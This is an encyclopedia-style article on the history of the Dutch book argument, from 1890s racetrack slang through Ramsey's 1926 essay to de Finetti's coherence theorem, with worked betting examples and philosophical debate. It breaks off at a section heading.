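# The original Dutch book argument of Ramsey and de Finetti

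## Betting odds, the name "Dutch book" and the measurement of belief before 1926

The Dutch book argument is an argument in the philosophy of probability that a person's degrees of belief ought to obey the same mathematical laws as the chances of dice and cards. Suppose that a person's confidence in an event fixes the price at which that person would buy or sell a bet on it. Then anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept some set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money overall whatever happens.

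For example, someone might be 70 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 50 per cent confident that it will not. That person would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost $1.20 together and exactly one of them pays $1, so the person loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti arrived at the argument independently. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, stated it in a few lines of "Truth and Probability", an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, based the whole theory of probability on it in "La prévision" (1937). Both took their framework of odds and stakes from betting, where combining bets to guarantee a profit was already an old practice.

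### Bets, prices and odds

A bet on an event pays its stake, *S*, if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Gamblers often use "stake" for the money they put down, but here that money is called the price. The betting quotient, *q*, is the price as a fraction of the stake, so the price is *qS*. The buyer gains *S* − *qS* if the event occurs and loses *qS* if it does not. A negative stake turns the buyer into a seller. For example, with *S* = −$1 and *q* = 0.5, the person receives 50 cents now and owes $1 if the event occurs.

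People like to buy cheap and sell dear, so not every price they accept for a bet reveals a belief. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, therefore call a bet fair for a person only if that person would take either side of it. If the ratio of price to stake is the same across all the person's fair bets on a proposition, that ratio is the betting quotient. The philosopher Alan Hájek links price to belief in the same way in *Dutch Book Arguments*. Someone with a credence of ½ that a coin will land heads values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents, which is both the highest price at which they would buy the bet and the lowest at which they would sell it. This is an idealisation, and using money adds another difficulty. In Hájek's example, someone who needs $1 for the bus home may gamble at terrible odds to get it, and the price then reflects the need for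 a bus ticket as much as any belief.

Bookmakers at racecourses quote odds instead of betting quotients. Odds of *a* to *b* against a horse mean that a customer stakes *b*, loses it if the horse loses, and gets it back plus *a* if the horse wins. The betting quotient is the price of the bet divided by its total payout, which is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Odds of 9 to 1 against therefore give a quotient of 1/10.

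The laws in question are the probability axioms in their finite form. Write P(*A*) for the probability of *A*.

- Probabilities are never negative: P(*A*) ≥ 0.
- A certain event has probability 1: P(*T*) = 1 if *T* must occur.
- The probability that one of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities: P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) if *A* and *B* cannot both occur.

If we ignore dead heats, the possible results of a horse race form a partition, which is a list of incompatible events ("Motor wins", "Elise wins" and so on) of which exactly one must occur. Some horse is certain to win, so by the second and third axioms the horses' probabilities of winning must sum to 1.

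### A bookmaker's mistake in 1895

The quotients a competent bookmaker offers sum to more than 1, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. If they come to 1.10, a customer who backs every horse so as to get back $100 has to lay out $110. Below 1 the advantage changes sides. A newspaper preserved one example, which the slang researcher Jonathan Lighter turned up and posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list (Lighter (2020), in *to "dutch"*). On 9 January 1895 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that a bookmaker named Joe "went after Motor money", and asked what kind of a "Dutch book" he had with three horses at these odds:

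| Horse | Odds against | Betting quotient | Price of a bet that pays $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 13 to 5 | 5/18 = 0.278 | $27.78 |
| Realization | 8 to 5 | 5/13 = 0.385 | $38.46 |
| Elise | 6 to 1 | 1/7 = 0.143 | $14.29 |
| All three | | 0.805 (before rounding) | $80.53 |

A customer who spread $80.53 over the three horses in these proportions would collect $100 whichever horse won, a profit of $19.47 at Joe's expense. Joe had presumably lengthened the odds on Motor to draw in bets. If he had offered Motor at 11 to 10 and left the other two prices alone, the sum would have been just over 1 and this guaranteed profit would have disappeared.

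All this holds only if no other horse ran, which is unclear from the quotation. If a fourth horse had won, the customer would have lost the $80.53. The customer could have covered a fourth horse too and still made a sure profit, provided Joe offered odds on it longer than about 4.1 to 1, because the first three quotients add up to 0.195 less than 1. Joe loses nothing just by offering these odds. If everyone had backed Motor and Motor had lost, he would have kept all the stakes. His loss becomes certain only once customers hold bets on all the horses in the right proportions. Racing people called the bad list of odds a "Dutch book", whereas philosophers use the name for the set of bets that exploits such a list.

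### Where the name came from

The phrase was already in use before the *Chronicle* printed it. The earliest citation Lighter found comes from the *Evansville Courier and Press* of 15 June 1894, which complained of people who passed for bookmakers while offering "what is commonly known in the ring as a Dutch book". If the phrase was common in 1894, it must be somewhat older in speech. It later became a verb. The *St. Paul Globe* explained in December 1902 that a player "Dutched" the book by backing every horse in the race, and that this had been easy when bookmakers chalked their prices in large figures on slates for everyone to read.

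The expression spread from racing to baseball and boxing, and its meaning loosened slightly. In October 1924 the *Chronicle* told readers how to "dutch the book" on the World Series: bet $1,000 on Washington in New York to win $1,200, and $1,000 on the Giants in San Francisco to win $1,250. The bettor gains $200 if Washington wins and $250 if the Giants do. New York's odds make Washington the outsider and San Francisco's make the Giants the outsider, so the profit comes from the disagreement between the two cities, not from one bookmaker's mistake. Economists would call this arbitrage. The axioms constrain one person's quotients but do not require two people to agree. The phrase was already used loosely by 1916, when a Denver want ad offered a cheap plot of land as a chance to Dutch the book, because the buyer could raise vegetables and chickens and "can't lose".

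The first known use of "Dutch book" in an academic journal came in 1955, sixty-one years after the Evansville paper and nearly thirty years after the argument itself. In *On confirmation and rational betting*, R. Sherman Lehman (1955), then at Stanford, described a bettor whose rates are so foolish that an opponent can win "no matter what happens". He wrote that bookmakers have to avoid this as a matter of practical necessity and that they call it a "dutch book". Lighter's clippings support his account. Ramsey had written only of "a book being made against you", and de Finetti's 1937 paper does not contain the term either, according to an entry from an online dictionary of mathematical words that Horn (2020) reproduces in *to "dutch"*, a reply on the same mailing list.

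None of this explains why the book is called Dutch, and there are several rival stories. One credits the canny Dutch merchants and actuaries of the seventeenth century, but Hájek, who reports it, thinks it rather speculative. The decision theorist Peter Wakker heard another around 1987, in which Dutch ship insurers of the nineteenth century combined their policies to make money whatever happened. Wakker recalls in *History of the Term Dutch Book* that the person who told it could later give no evidence. Both stories also get the meaning of the phrase backwards, since they cast the Dutch as clever bookmakers who cannot lose, while in the American papers of the 1890s a Dutch book is the work of an incompetent who cannot win.

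The gangster Dutch Schultz, whom Wakker also lists as a candidate, is easier to dismiss because he was born in 1901, when the phrase had already been in print for seven years.

The remaining explanation is Anglo-Dutch rivalry. English has many insults containing "Dutch", which Wakker traces to the rival fleets of the seventeenth century and Horn to the "herring wars" over the North Sea. Horn's list, drawn from Farmer and Henley's slang dictionary, includes "Dutch courage", "Dutch consolation" and "Dutch bargain", a bargain all on one side. A botched book would fit this pattern, but Evansville, Indiana, is across the Atlantic from the herring fleets and its use of the phrase came two centuries later. Horn answers that the old hostility could have gone on generating new insults long afterwards, but concedes that "Dutch treat" looks American and probably refers to the Pennsylvania Dutch, who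 were German-speaking. Lighter likewise presumes that the "Dutch" of "Dutch book" meant German, and leaves the question open. An ethnic slur of some kind is the most likely guess, but the reason for "Dutch" is unknown.

In racing, the bookmaker posts the odds and is the victim of a Dutch book. In most philosophical versions, as Hájek observes, the person being examined posts the odds, and the "bookie" is the opponent who exploits them. A few authors keep the racing arrangement. In Skyrms's example, a bookie deals in contracts that each pay a pound of gold if a named horse wins. Separate contracts on Stewball and on Molly cost two ounces together, yet the bookie will pay four ounces for a single contract on "Stewball or Molly". A customer who buys the first two and sells the third is two ounces of gold better off before the race begins. The logic is the same whichever side is called the bookmaker,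 but a reader who comes to the argument from racing may well at first mistake which side is the victim.

### Belief and betting before Ramsey

Gamblers knew how to profit from bad prices, but they had no use for the idea that a price measures a state of mind. Mathematicians had long connected probabilities with wagers, but they usually reasoned from the probability to the wager. Joseph Bertrand's *Calcul des probabilités* (1889) gives a comic example, aimed at Condorcet's calculation of the chance that the sun will rise. Paul bets Peter that it will, and "The theory fixes the stakes," as Davis (1891) translated the line in a review for American readers. Paul receives one franc each morning the sun comes up and pays a million if it does not. Peter loses daily until he takes Paul north of the Arctic Circle, where the sun stays down for a month and Paul loses thirty million.

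For Bertrand, proper probability came from counting equally likely cases. His view mattered because, as Bru judges in *Les leçons de calcul des probabilités de Joseph Bertrand*, his treatise was probably the most discussed and most copied textbook on the subject between 1888 and 1940. Bertrand recognized that some probabilities vary from person to person. In his example, the King of Siam is forty years old, and the probability that he will live another ten years is different for us, for his doctor, and for conspirators who have arranged to strangle him tomorrow. Bertrand used the example as a warning about estimating an unknown probability from observed frequencies, which works only if the probability has a determinate value, and the king's has none. Davis concluded that the method applies to objective probability and not to subjective probability. Neither Bertrand nor Davis asked how to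 measure the doctor's belief.

John Maynard Keynes, the economist, took up the relation between probability and belief directly in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), and made it a matter of logic. The book's fundamental thesis, as Broad (1922) summarised it in a largely approving review, is that probability is a relation between propositions, comparable to implication. Evidence that falls short of proving a conclusion may still support it to some degree, and that degree is how confident it is rational to be. On this view the doctor and the conspirators have different evidence, and each body of evidence has its own logical bearing on the king's survival, whatever anyone happens to feel about it. (Ramsey would deny that there were any such relations to perceive.)

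Keynes also doubted that these degrees could always be numbers, or even that they could always be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and whether to take the umbrella is a matter for caprice. He replied to the objection that insurers put a figure on almost anything by saying that underwriters themselves count a risk as properly insurable if they can estimate its probability within narrow limits or if, in words that Hájek quotes, "it is possible to make a 'book' which covers all possibilities". An underwriter with such a book profits whatever happens and needs no opinion about which outcome is likely. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from prices, because a professional's quotations may reflect nothing except the wish to balance the book. Keynes's remark also shows that English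 readers in 1921 needed no explanation of the bookmaker's sense of "book".

The French mathematician Émile Borel reviewed Keynes's treatise in 1924 and proposed measuring belief by bets, with the stakes a person will accept fixing the probability. He disagreed fundamentally with Keynes, who did not regard probability as measurable (Sakai 2021, *Émile Borel Versus John Maynard Keynes*). Hardly anyone noticed Borel's proposal at the time. According to von Plato (2012), in *De Finetti's subjective probabilities*, mathematicians in the 1920s paid no attention to subjective probability, apart from Borel's essay and a little else. Galavotti (1991), in *The notion of subjective probability*, names the 1924 review as the only anticipation of Ramsey's definition of probability as degree of belief.

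In a 1939 book, Borel again measured an individual's probability for an event by the bet that individual would accept. He called a value objective when a number of equally well-informed people share it. His example is a reasonable person who knows nothing about the twelve horses in a race and has to give the probability that a particular one will win. This person would rather not answer, but if pressed could only say 1/12. The American probabilist J. L. Doob rejected this in his review of the book, Doob (1939), *Shorter Notices*, arguing that someone who knows nothing about the horses also knows nothing about the probabilities and should say nothing.

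Doob's complaint is about where the number comes from. Even if one accepts a definition by bets, it doesn't explain why the numbers read off a person's bets must sum to 1. Twelve answers of 1/12 do, but Joe's three prices in San Francisco did not. Galavotti credits Borel with the definition, but Hájek dates the argument that closes this second gap from Ramsey's essay of 1926. He also notes that the philosopher John Earman has found some anticipation of the argument in the work of Thomas Bayes, published in 1764.

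## Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", 1926

Ramsey was twenty-three and a fellow in mathematics at King's College, Cambridge, when he wrote "Truth and Probability". He read most of it to the Moral Sciences Club, the university's philosophy society. After he died in January 1930, aged twenty-six, his friend Richard Braithwaite published it in a volume of Ramsey's papers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), the essay started from Ramsey's criticisms of Keynes, some of which he had first published as an undergraduate in 1922.

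In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) made what he considered the obvious objection to Keynes, that the logical relations of probability do not seem to exist. Keynes thought that people could perceive at least some of these relations, but Ramsey could not, and he suspected that nobody else could either, since people agree so little about which relation connects any two propositions. Even in the simplest cases, which ought to be the easiest, he thought no one could tell, for example, how probable "that is blue" makes "this is red". He compared this to everyone knowing the laws of geometry but being unable to tell whether a given object was round or square. When he had to estimate such a probability himself, he imagined that one proposition was all he knew and guessed how confident he would then be of the other. He concluded that he should study confidence, and for that he needed a way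 to measure it.

### Belief as readiness to act

To call someone two-thirds certain of something, we need a scale of belief with numbers as meaningful as those for length. Two rods laid end to end have a length equal to the sum of their lengths. Mohs' scale ranks minerals by hardness and gives diamond a 10, but Ramsey pointed out that its numbers are arbitrary, because nothing in the scale corresponds to addition. Ranking beliefs from weakest to strongest is not enough for the same reason.

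Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. Bertrand Russell had objected to theories of this kind that many beliefs never lead to action. Ramsey replied that a lump of arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, and that the degree of a belief likewise depends on how it would make a person act in suitable circumstances. He rejected the alternative of measuring belief by the intensity of a feeling of conviction. He thought this view "observably false", because people feel practically nothing about the things they take for granted. He also argued that the natural unit for a sensation is the smallest difference a person can notice, and he saw no reason why equal steps in probability should contain equal numbers of these units.

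The traditional way to measure a person's belief was to propose a bet and see the lowest odds they would accept. Ramsey called this method "fundamentally sound", but thought it insufficiently general and bound to be inexact. An extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, so money is an inexact measure of what a bet is worth to them. People may also enjoy or dislike the excitement of gambling, or bet for some other reason, such as to make a book. The offer of a bet may even change the opinion it is meant to measure, just as an electric charge introduced to measure a field can disturb the field. Small stakes reduce the problem of money's diminishing value, but people may not bother to bet over trifles. Ramsey therefore measured stakes by their value to the person instead of in money, while de Finetti later accepted small money stakes despite their drawbacks.

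For this he borrowed the psychological theory that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He admitted that the theory was "now universally discarded" but thought that, like Newtonian mechanics, it was near enough to the truth to be useful. People may want anything, including other people's pleasure. To allow for doubt, he assumed that when a good or bad outcome depends on an uncertain proposition, a person multiplies the outcome's value by a fraction, which he defined as the person's degree of belief in the proposition.

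His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one of the two roads is probably right. The traveller sets off along it and then sees someone half a mile away across the fields who could give directions. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the detour worth making to ask. Let *r* be the value of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *f*(*d*) the cost of the longest detour, *d*, that the traveller would just be willing to make. The degree of belief that this is the right road is then

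*p* = 1 − *f*(*d*)/(*r* − *w*).

Suppose that the right place is worth 100 and the wrong one 40, a difference of 60, and that the longest detour worth making loses the traveller 15. Then *p* = 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. To see why, suppose the traveller makes four such journeys and is on the right road in three. Never asking means one wrong arrival, a loss of 60. Asking every time means four detours at 15 each, also a loss of 60, so a longer detour would not be worth making. If the traveller would accept a detour that loses 24, the degree of belief would be only 0.6.

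Ramsey thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", even when no bookmaker is involved. In his example, anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

### Measuring values and beliefs from choices

The crossroads formula requires numbers for the values of the two destinations and the disadvantage of the detour. Ramsey's general method starts without these numbers and derives both values and degrees of belief from a person's choices between options whose outcomes are whole possible worlds. Ramsey labels these worlds with Greek letters.

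If the person cares about the proposition on which an option depends, their choices reflect desire as well as belief. For example, football supporters who are offered a prize if their team wins already want it to win. Ramsey therefore began with an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity does not in itself matter to the person. ("Ethically" has nothing to do with morality here.) For most people, "this coin will land heads" is ethically neutral.

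Call the neutral proposition *N*, and suppose the person prefers world α to world β. Offer a choice between these two options:

- α if *N* is true, β if it is false
- β if *N* is true, α if it is false

Someone who thought *N* more likely than not would choose the option that gives α if *N* is true. Someone with no preference between the two options believes *N* to degree ½. Ramsey can therefore define a degree of belief of ½ before assigning numbers to values.

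Ramsey next used *N* to measure values. Suppose the person is offered a choice between "α if *N*, δ if not" and "β if *N*, γ if not". The person is equally confident in *N* and not-*N*, so indifference between the options means that α + δ = β + γ. Equivalently, α − β = γ − δ, so the gap in value between α and β equals the gap between γ and δ. Ramsey listed eight axioms under which such comparisons yield a numerical scale. One requires that if option A is equivalent to option B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Another requires that for any two values there is one exactly halfway between them. If we assign 0 to one outcome and 100 to a better one, the halfway outcome gets 50, the outcome halfway between that and the better one gets 75, and so on. The choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, as with temperature, but it does not affect the ratio of one gap to another.

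Such ratios are all that is needed to measure belief in any other proposition, *A*. If the person is indifferent between having α for certain and a gamble that gives β if *A* is true and γ if it is false, the degree of belief in *A* is

(α − γ)/(β − γ).

The traveller's numbers fit this formula. Giving up 15 to be sure of the right place is worth 100 − 15 = 85. Carrying on without asking gives 100 or 40, and (85 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.75. *A* no longer has to be ethically neutral, because *A* is now true in world β and false in world γ, so the values of these worlds already include whatever the person feels about *A*.

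Ramsey similarly defined the degree of belief in *B* given *A* by the odds the person would accept on *B* in a bet that counts only if *A* is true. He noted that people often made such called-off bets in the eighteenth century.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced a way of measuring value similar to Ramsey's in 1944, and economists adopted it. Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, a chapter for a forthcoming Cambridge companion to Ramsey, judges Ramsey's version more general. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries with known probabilities, whereas Ramsey needed only the person's own preferences. Economists still neglected his essay for over twenty years.

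### The four laws

From these definitions and axioms Ramsey derived what he called the fundamental laws of probable belief. If P now stands for a person's degree of belief, they are:

1. P(*A*) + P(not-*A*) = 1
2. P(*A* given *B*) + P(not-*A* given *B*) = 1
3. P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)
4. P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* and not-*B*) = P(*A*)

Law 4 contains the addition axiom. If *C* and *D* are incompatible, substituting "*C* or *D*" for *A* and *C* for *B* gives P(*C*) + P(*D*) = P(*C* or *D*).

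The proof of Law 1 takes a line or two. A gamble that gives β if *A* is true and γ if *A* is false can also be described as one that gives γ if not-*A* is true and β if not-*A* is false. Under the first description, the formula gives P(*A*) = (α − γ)/(β − γ). Under the second, it gives P(not-*A*) = (α − β)/(γ − β), which equals (β − α)/(β − γ). The two probabilities add up to 1. The proof works only if the person values the gamble in the same way however it is described.

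The proof of law 3 uses two gambles, one inside the other. Suppose a person believes *A* to degree 0.5 and *B* given *A* to degree 0.4. Gaining 10 if *A* is true and losing 10 if it is false is as good to this person as doing nothing. Now replace the gain of 10 with a gamble worth the same to them, which gains 40 if *B* is true and loses 10 if it is false (0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 10). The combined gamble gains 40 if *A* and *B* are both true and loses 10 otherwise, and is still as good as doing nothing. By the formula, the degree of belief in "*A* and *B*" is (0 + 10)/(40 + 10) = 0.2, which is 0.5 × 0.4. Law 4 follows from laws 2 and 3.

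Ramsey left much of the underlying logic unfinished because he thought that working it out in detail would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two.

### The cunning better

Ramsey raised the possibility of losing a bet only after proving the four laws of probability. Degrees of belief that broke these laws, he wrote, would be inconsistent because they would violate the laws of preference between options. A person with such beliefs would make choices that depended on the precise form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". Such a person could "have a book made against him by a cunning better" (someone who bets) and would then lose whatever happened. Ramsey did not specify the bets in such a book for any of the four laws.

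On the next page he distinguished two kinds of consistency. The first is within a single proposition: anyone with a definite degree of belief in it is willing to bet on it at the same odds for any stake, if stakes are measured in value rather than money. The second is between the odds on different propositions. If a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, these odds fit together so "as shall prevent a book being made against you". This is the converse claim, that obeying the laws is enough to rule out a book. Ramsey did not prove it, but Lehman and John Kemeny each published a proof in 1955.

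### Imprudence or inconsistency?

Philosophers disagree about the purpose of Ramsey's remark on the cunning better. Suppose someone believes both *A* and not-*A* to degree 0.6, which breaks law 1. Like the buyer of the two tickets on tomorrow's weather, this person pays too much for a pair of bets. They pay 60 units of value for each of two 100-unit bets, one on *A* and one on not-*A*, so they spend 120 units to get a certain 100.

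On one reading, the loss itself is the reason to obey the laws of probability. Zappia presents the argument this way, saying that degrees of belief had to obey these laws because a cunning better could otherwise exploit the person who held them. The chapter supports this by quoting Ramsey's remark, but with an ellipsis that leaves out the words about the form in which the options are offered, on which the rival reading depends.

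The threat of a loss is not very persuasive as practical advice. The person can refuse to bet and may never meet a cunning better. The person could even make money at the same prices, since someone who would buy each bet at 60 would also sell each at 60, taking in 120 and paying out 100. Hájek uses the name "Czech Book Argument" for the parallel argument from sure gains, which concludes that people ought to break the laws of probability. He thinks the original argument survives if we let people accept bets that look better than fair to them as well as bets that look exactly fair. Patrick Maher raised a more basic objection in 1993, arguing that even if a person's beliefs and values commit them to bets that are certain to lose, the commitment is not necessarily irrational.

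On the other reading, the loss is only a symptom. The person in the example has valued one and the same option in two ways:

| Transaction | Result if *A* is true | Result if *A* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a 100-unit bet on *A* for 60 | +40 | −60 |
| Buy a 100-unit bet on not-*A* for 60 | −60 | +40 |
| Sell a 100-unit bet on *A* for 40 | −60 | +40 |

Buying the bet on not-*A* for 60 has the same results as selling the bet on *A* for 40, so the person in effect buys a bet on *A* for 60 and sells it for 40. The fault is having two prices for the same bet, whether or not anyone exploits it.

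Skyrms defended this reading of Ramsey, and Armendt developed it in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993). Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time, when those evaluations guide choice. He treats the story of the cunning bettor as a drama that illustrates the fault, so it does not matter that such people are rare. He also accepts that a big enough reward could make it worth having inconsistent beliefs, in which case a rational choice would lead to an irrational belief.

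Ramsey's text fits Armendt's reading better. He proved the laws of probability before he introduced the bettor, located the inconsistency in the person's preferences, and described the laws as an extension of formal logic to partial beliefs. His remark about preventing a book is the best evidence for the other reading, because there he describes consistency by the protection it gives. But he does not say that people should be consistent to get that protection.

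Armendt's account may not cover every violation. If someone prices a bet on "*A* or *B*" differently from separate bets on *A* and *B* taken together, the charge that they have given one thing two prices depends on the package principle, that a set of bets is worth the sum of what its members are worth separately. Susan Vineberg raises the different objection that a person can break the laws of probability without making two judgements about anything. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it, which breaks the laws if they require certainty about every mathematical truth. Armendt's partial answer is that a bet paying $1 on a logical truth amounts to a gift of $1, so a person who prices it at 90 cents has undervalued a gift. That seems right for obvious truths, but it is a stretch to call people divided in mind for failing to recognise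 a truth that took mathematicians centuries to prove.

In *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Colin Howson (1993) drops the willingness to bet and takes a person's degree of belief to be the betting quotient they believe gives neither side an advantage. Given an assumption about how bets add up, if a set of bets at those quotients is certain to lose, the quotients cannot all be fair and the person is wrong to think they are. The same follows if the bets are certain to gain, so the Czech book does not undermine his argument. In the example, 60 cannot be a fair price for both bets, whoever buys or sells them.

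Maher argued in 1997 that this account, which Howson had also given in a book with Peter Urbach, fails to explain fairness without relying on preference and utility. Vineberg adds the counterexample of someone who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. That person could reasonably be 50 per cent confident that the statement is true while knowing that ½ is not the fair betting quotient.

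David Christensen thought that the fault should lie in the beliefs themselves. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), he imagines creatures who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of *A* than of "*A* or *B*", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it had no preferences to be inconsistent. He therefore denied that a degree of belief consists in certain betting preferences. On his view, a degree of belief "sanctions" certain odds as fair, other things being equal, even for someone who has good reason not to bet. If anyone can work out from those odds alone how to guarantee the bettor a loss, the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that sanction them. He did not claim that this argument was conclusive.

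Maher objected in 1997 that arguments of this kind tend to beg the question against their most interesting opponents. Take someone who holds that, without any evidence, one may believe both *A* and not-*A* to degree 0.2. This person might agree that 20 is a fair price for buying a 100-unit bet on *A*, but would deny that it is a fair price for selling one. Christensen's argument assumes that a degree of belief sanctions both sides of a bet. This opponent rejects that assumption, and Christensen's appeal to intuition will not persuade someone who does not share the intuition.

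Mahtani's later version, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, stays closer to formal logic. In this version, a person is incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The bets in the 0.6 example meet this condition, since they lose 20 whatever *A* means.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that arguments from axioms about preference, such as Ramsey's, also depend on a link between beliefs and preferences, so relying on those axioms instead of the cunning better would not by itself avoid these difficulties. Ramsey became dissatisfied with this part of his work. In a note of 1929, which Zappia quotes, he wrote that the defect of his paper was that "it took partial belief as a psychological phenomenon" for a psychologist to define and measure. Russell took this as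 a change of mind, but Ramsey died the following January, and it is unclear from the note what view he would have adopted instead.

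## De Finetti's coherence theorem, 1928 to 1937

De Finetti wrote out the bets that make up a book as a system of equations, which Ramsey never did, and made the absence of such a book the only premise of his theory. By his own account, he had finished a complete exposition of subjective probability by April 1928, when he was twenty-one. He left it unpublished but presented some of its ideas at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna. He published several short papers in 1930 and a philosophical essay without formulas, "Probabilismo", in 1931. The mathematics appeared the same year in a Polish journal. *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad* (de Finetti, 1931, cited by the title of its Spanish translation) proved the addition law from bets. He lectured on the whole theory in Paris in May 1935, and the Institut Henri Poincaré printed the lectures in 1937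 as "La prévision".

Ramsey's essay appeared only in 1931, and one of de Finetti's 1930 papers already uses bets to measure belief. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, concludes that the two discoveries were completely independent. The bibliography of *La prévision* (1937) has more than fifty entries, including over twenty of de Finetti's own works, but none by Ramsey, Keynes or Borel. In 1938 de Finetti published an article on the Cambridge probability theorists that discussed Keynes and Harold Jeffreys but not Ramsey, which would be strange if he had read "Truth and Probability". His English was also poor. He understood little of Keynes's book when he looked at it in 1929, and studied it properly only in German. Gillies also cites a note that de Finetti added to the 1964 English translation of *La prévision* as evidence that de Finetti did not read Ramsey until after 1937.

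De Finetti traced his method to a remark in Bertrand's textbook. Bertrand had observed that someone who judges two events equally probable would be just as willing to let an advantage depend on one as on the other.

### Prices and coherence

In the 1931 paper, de Finetti imagines a person running a betting bank who must set a price, *p*, for a ticket that pays one lira if an event *E* occurs, and then buy or sell as many tickets at that price as the public wants. In 1937 he defines *p* more compactly as the rate at which the person would exchange a sum *S* that depends on *E* for the certain sum *pS*. An opponent chooses *S*, which may be positive or negative, after hearing *p*.

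A person is coherent if no choice of stakes on the events they have priced guarantees the opponent a gain. De Finetti's example is a contest with two Italian competitors, A and B. The person prices a win for A at 0.60, a win for B at 0.20 and an Italian victory at 0.75. The opponent buys a 100-lire ticket on an Italian victory from the person for 75 lire and sells the person 100-lire tickets on A and B for 60 and 20 lire. If an Italian wins, the opponent collects 100 lire and pays out 100; otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, the opponent keeps 5 lire. If the person had priced an Italian victory at 0.80, the same trades would have earned the opponent nothing.

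De Finetti's Italian word was *coerenza*. Howson (2024) takes it to mean consistency as well as coherence, and in *Beyond finite additivity* calls de Finetti's condition a "criterion of consistency for fair betting quotients". The 1931 paper supports this reading, where de Finetti described incoherent assignments as intrinsically contradictory and compared the rules of probability to those of formal logic.

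The logical consistency of a set of assertions is a special case of coherence, as Dickey, Eaton and Sudderth (2009) point out in *De Finetti Coherence and Logical Consistency*. Suppose someone asserts several propositions with complete certainty, and so would pay 100 lire for a 100-lire ticket on each. If the propositions cannot all be true, at least one ticket is always worthless and the person is sure to lose. If they can all be true, there is a possible outcome in which every ticket returns its price, so no set of bets guarantees a loss. Gillies still prefers to keep the two terms separate, because "consistency" already has a meaning in deductive logic.

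### The determinant proof

Take a partition *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ with prices *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and let the opponent buy a bet on each event with stakes *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ. The bets cost the opponent Σ*p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ altogether. If *E*ₕ occurs, only the bet on *E*ₕ pays, so the opponent's gain is

*G*ₕ = *S*ₕ − Σ*p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ.

Each event gives one such equation, so there are *n* linear equations in the *n* unknown stakes. The determinant of the system, a number calculated from its coefficients, is 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ. When the determinant is not zero, the equations have a solution for any values on the left-hand side. So unless the prices sum to 1, the opponent can decide how much to win in each case and then solve for the stakes that produce those winnings.

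Suppose the prices are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the opponent wants to win 10, 20 or 30, depending on which of the three events occurs. If *K* is the total cost Σ*p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ, each stake is *S*ₕ = *G*ₕ + *K*. Multiplying each of these equations by *p*ₕ and adding them gives *K* = Σ*p*ₕ*G*ₕ/(1 − Σ*p*ₕ). In this example *K* = 22/(−0.2) = −110, so the stakes are −100, −90 and −80.

| Event | Price | Opponent's stake | Cost to opponent | Opponent's gain if it occurs |
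|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E*₁ | 0.5 | −100 | −50 | −100 + 110 = 10 |
| *E*₂ | 0.4 | −90 | −36 | −90 + 110 = 20 |
| *E*₃ | 0.3 | −80 | −24 | −80 + 110 = 30 |
| Total | 1.2 | | −110 | |

The stakes are negative because the opponent is selling. The person pays 110 for three tickets, exactly one of which will pay off, and it will pay at most 100.

De Finetti noted that equal stakes are enough to show incoherence, since the opponent's gain is then (1 − Σ*p*ᵢ)*S* whichever event occurs. If the probabilities sum to 1.2, for example, stakes of −100 win the opponent 20. The determinant argument gives a stronger result, that the opponent can choose any amount to win for each event, however large.

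If the prices do sum to 1, multiplying each gain by its price and adding gives

Σ*p*ₕ*G*ₕ = (1 − Σ*p*ₕ) Σ*p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ = 0.

Gillies explains this sum as the opponent's expected gain, calculated with the person's own probabilities. If no price is negative, the gains cannot all be positive, because the sum would then be positive too. The condition about negative prices is necessary. Prices of 1.2 and −0.2 also sum to 1 and make the determinant zero, but whoever takes a ticket at −0.2 receives money for accepting it. De Finetti therefore proved separately that every price must lie between 0 and 1. (He also extended the result to overlapping events in 1931, by splitting them into incompatible cases, so he had a version of the general converse long before 1955.)

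The addition law follows from comparing two partitions. If A and B are incompatible, then "A", "B" and "neither" form a partition, and so do "A or B" and "neither". The prices in each partition must sum to 1, so the price of "A or B" equals the price of A plus the price of B.

### Called-off bets and the product law

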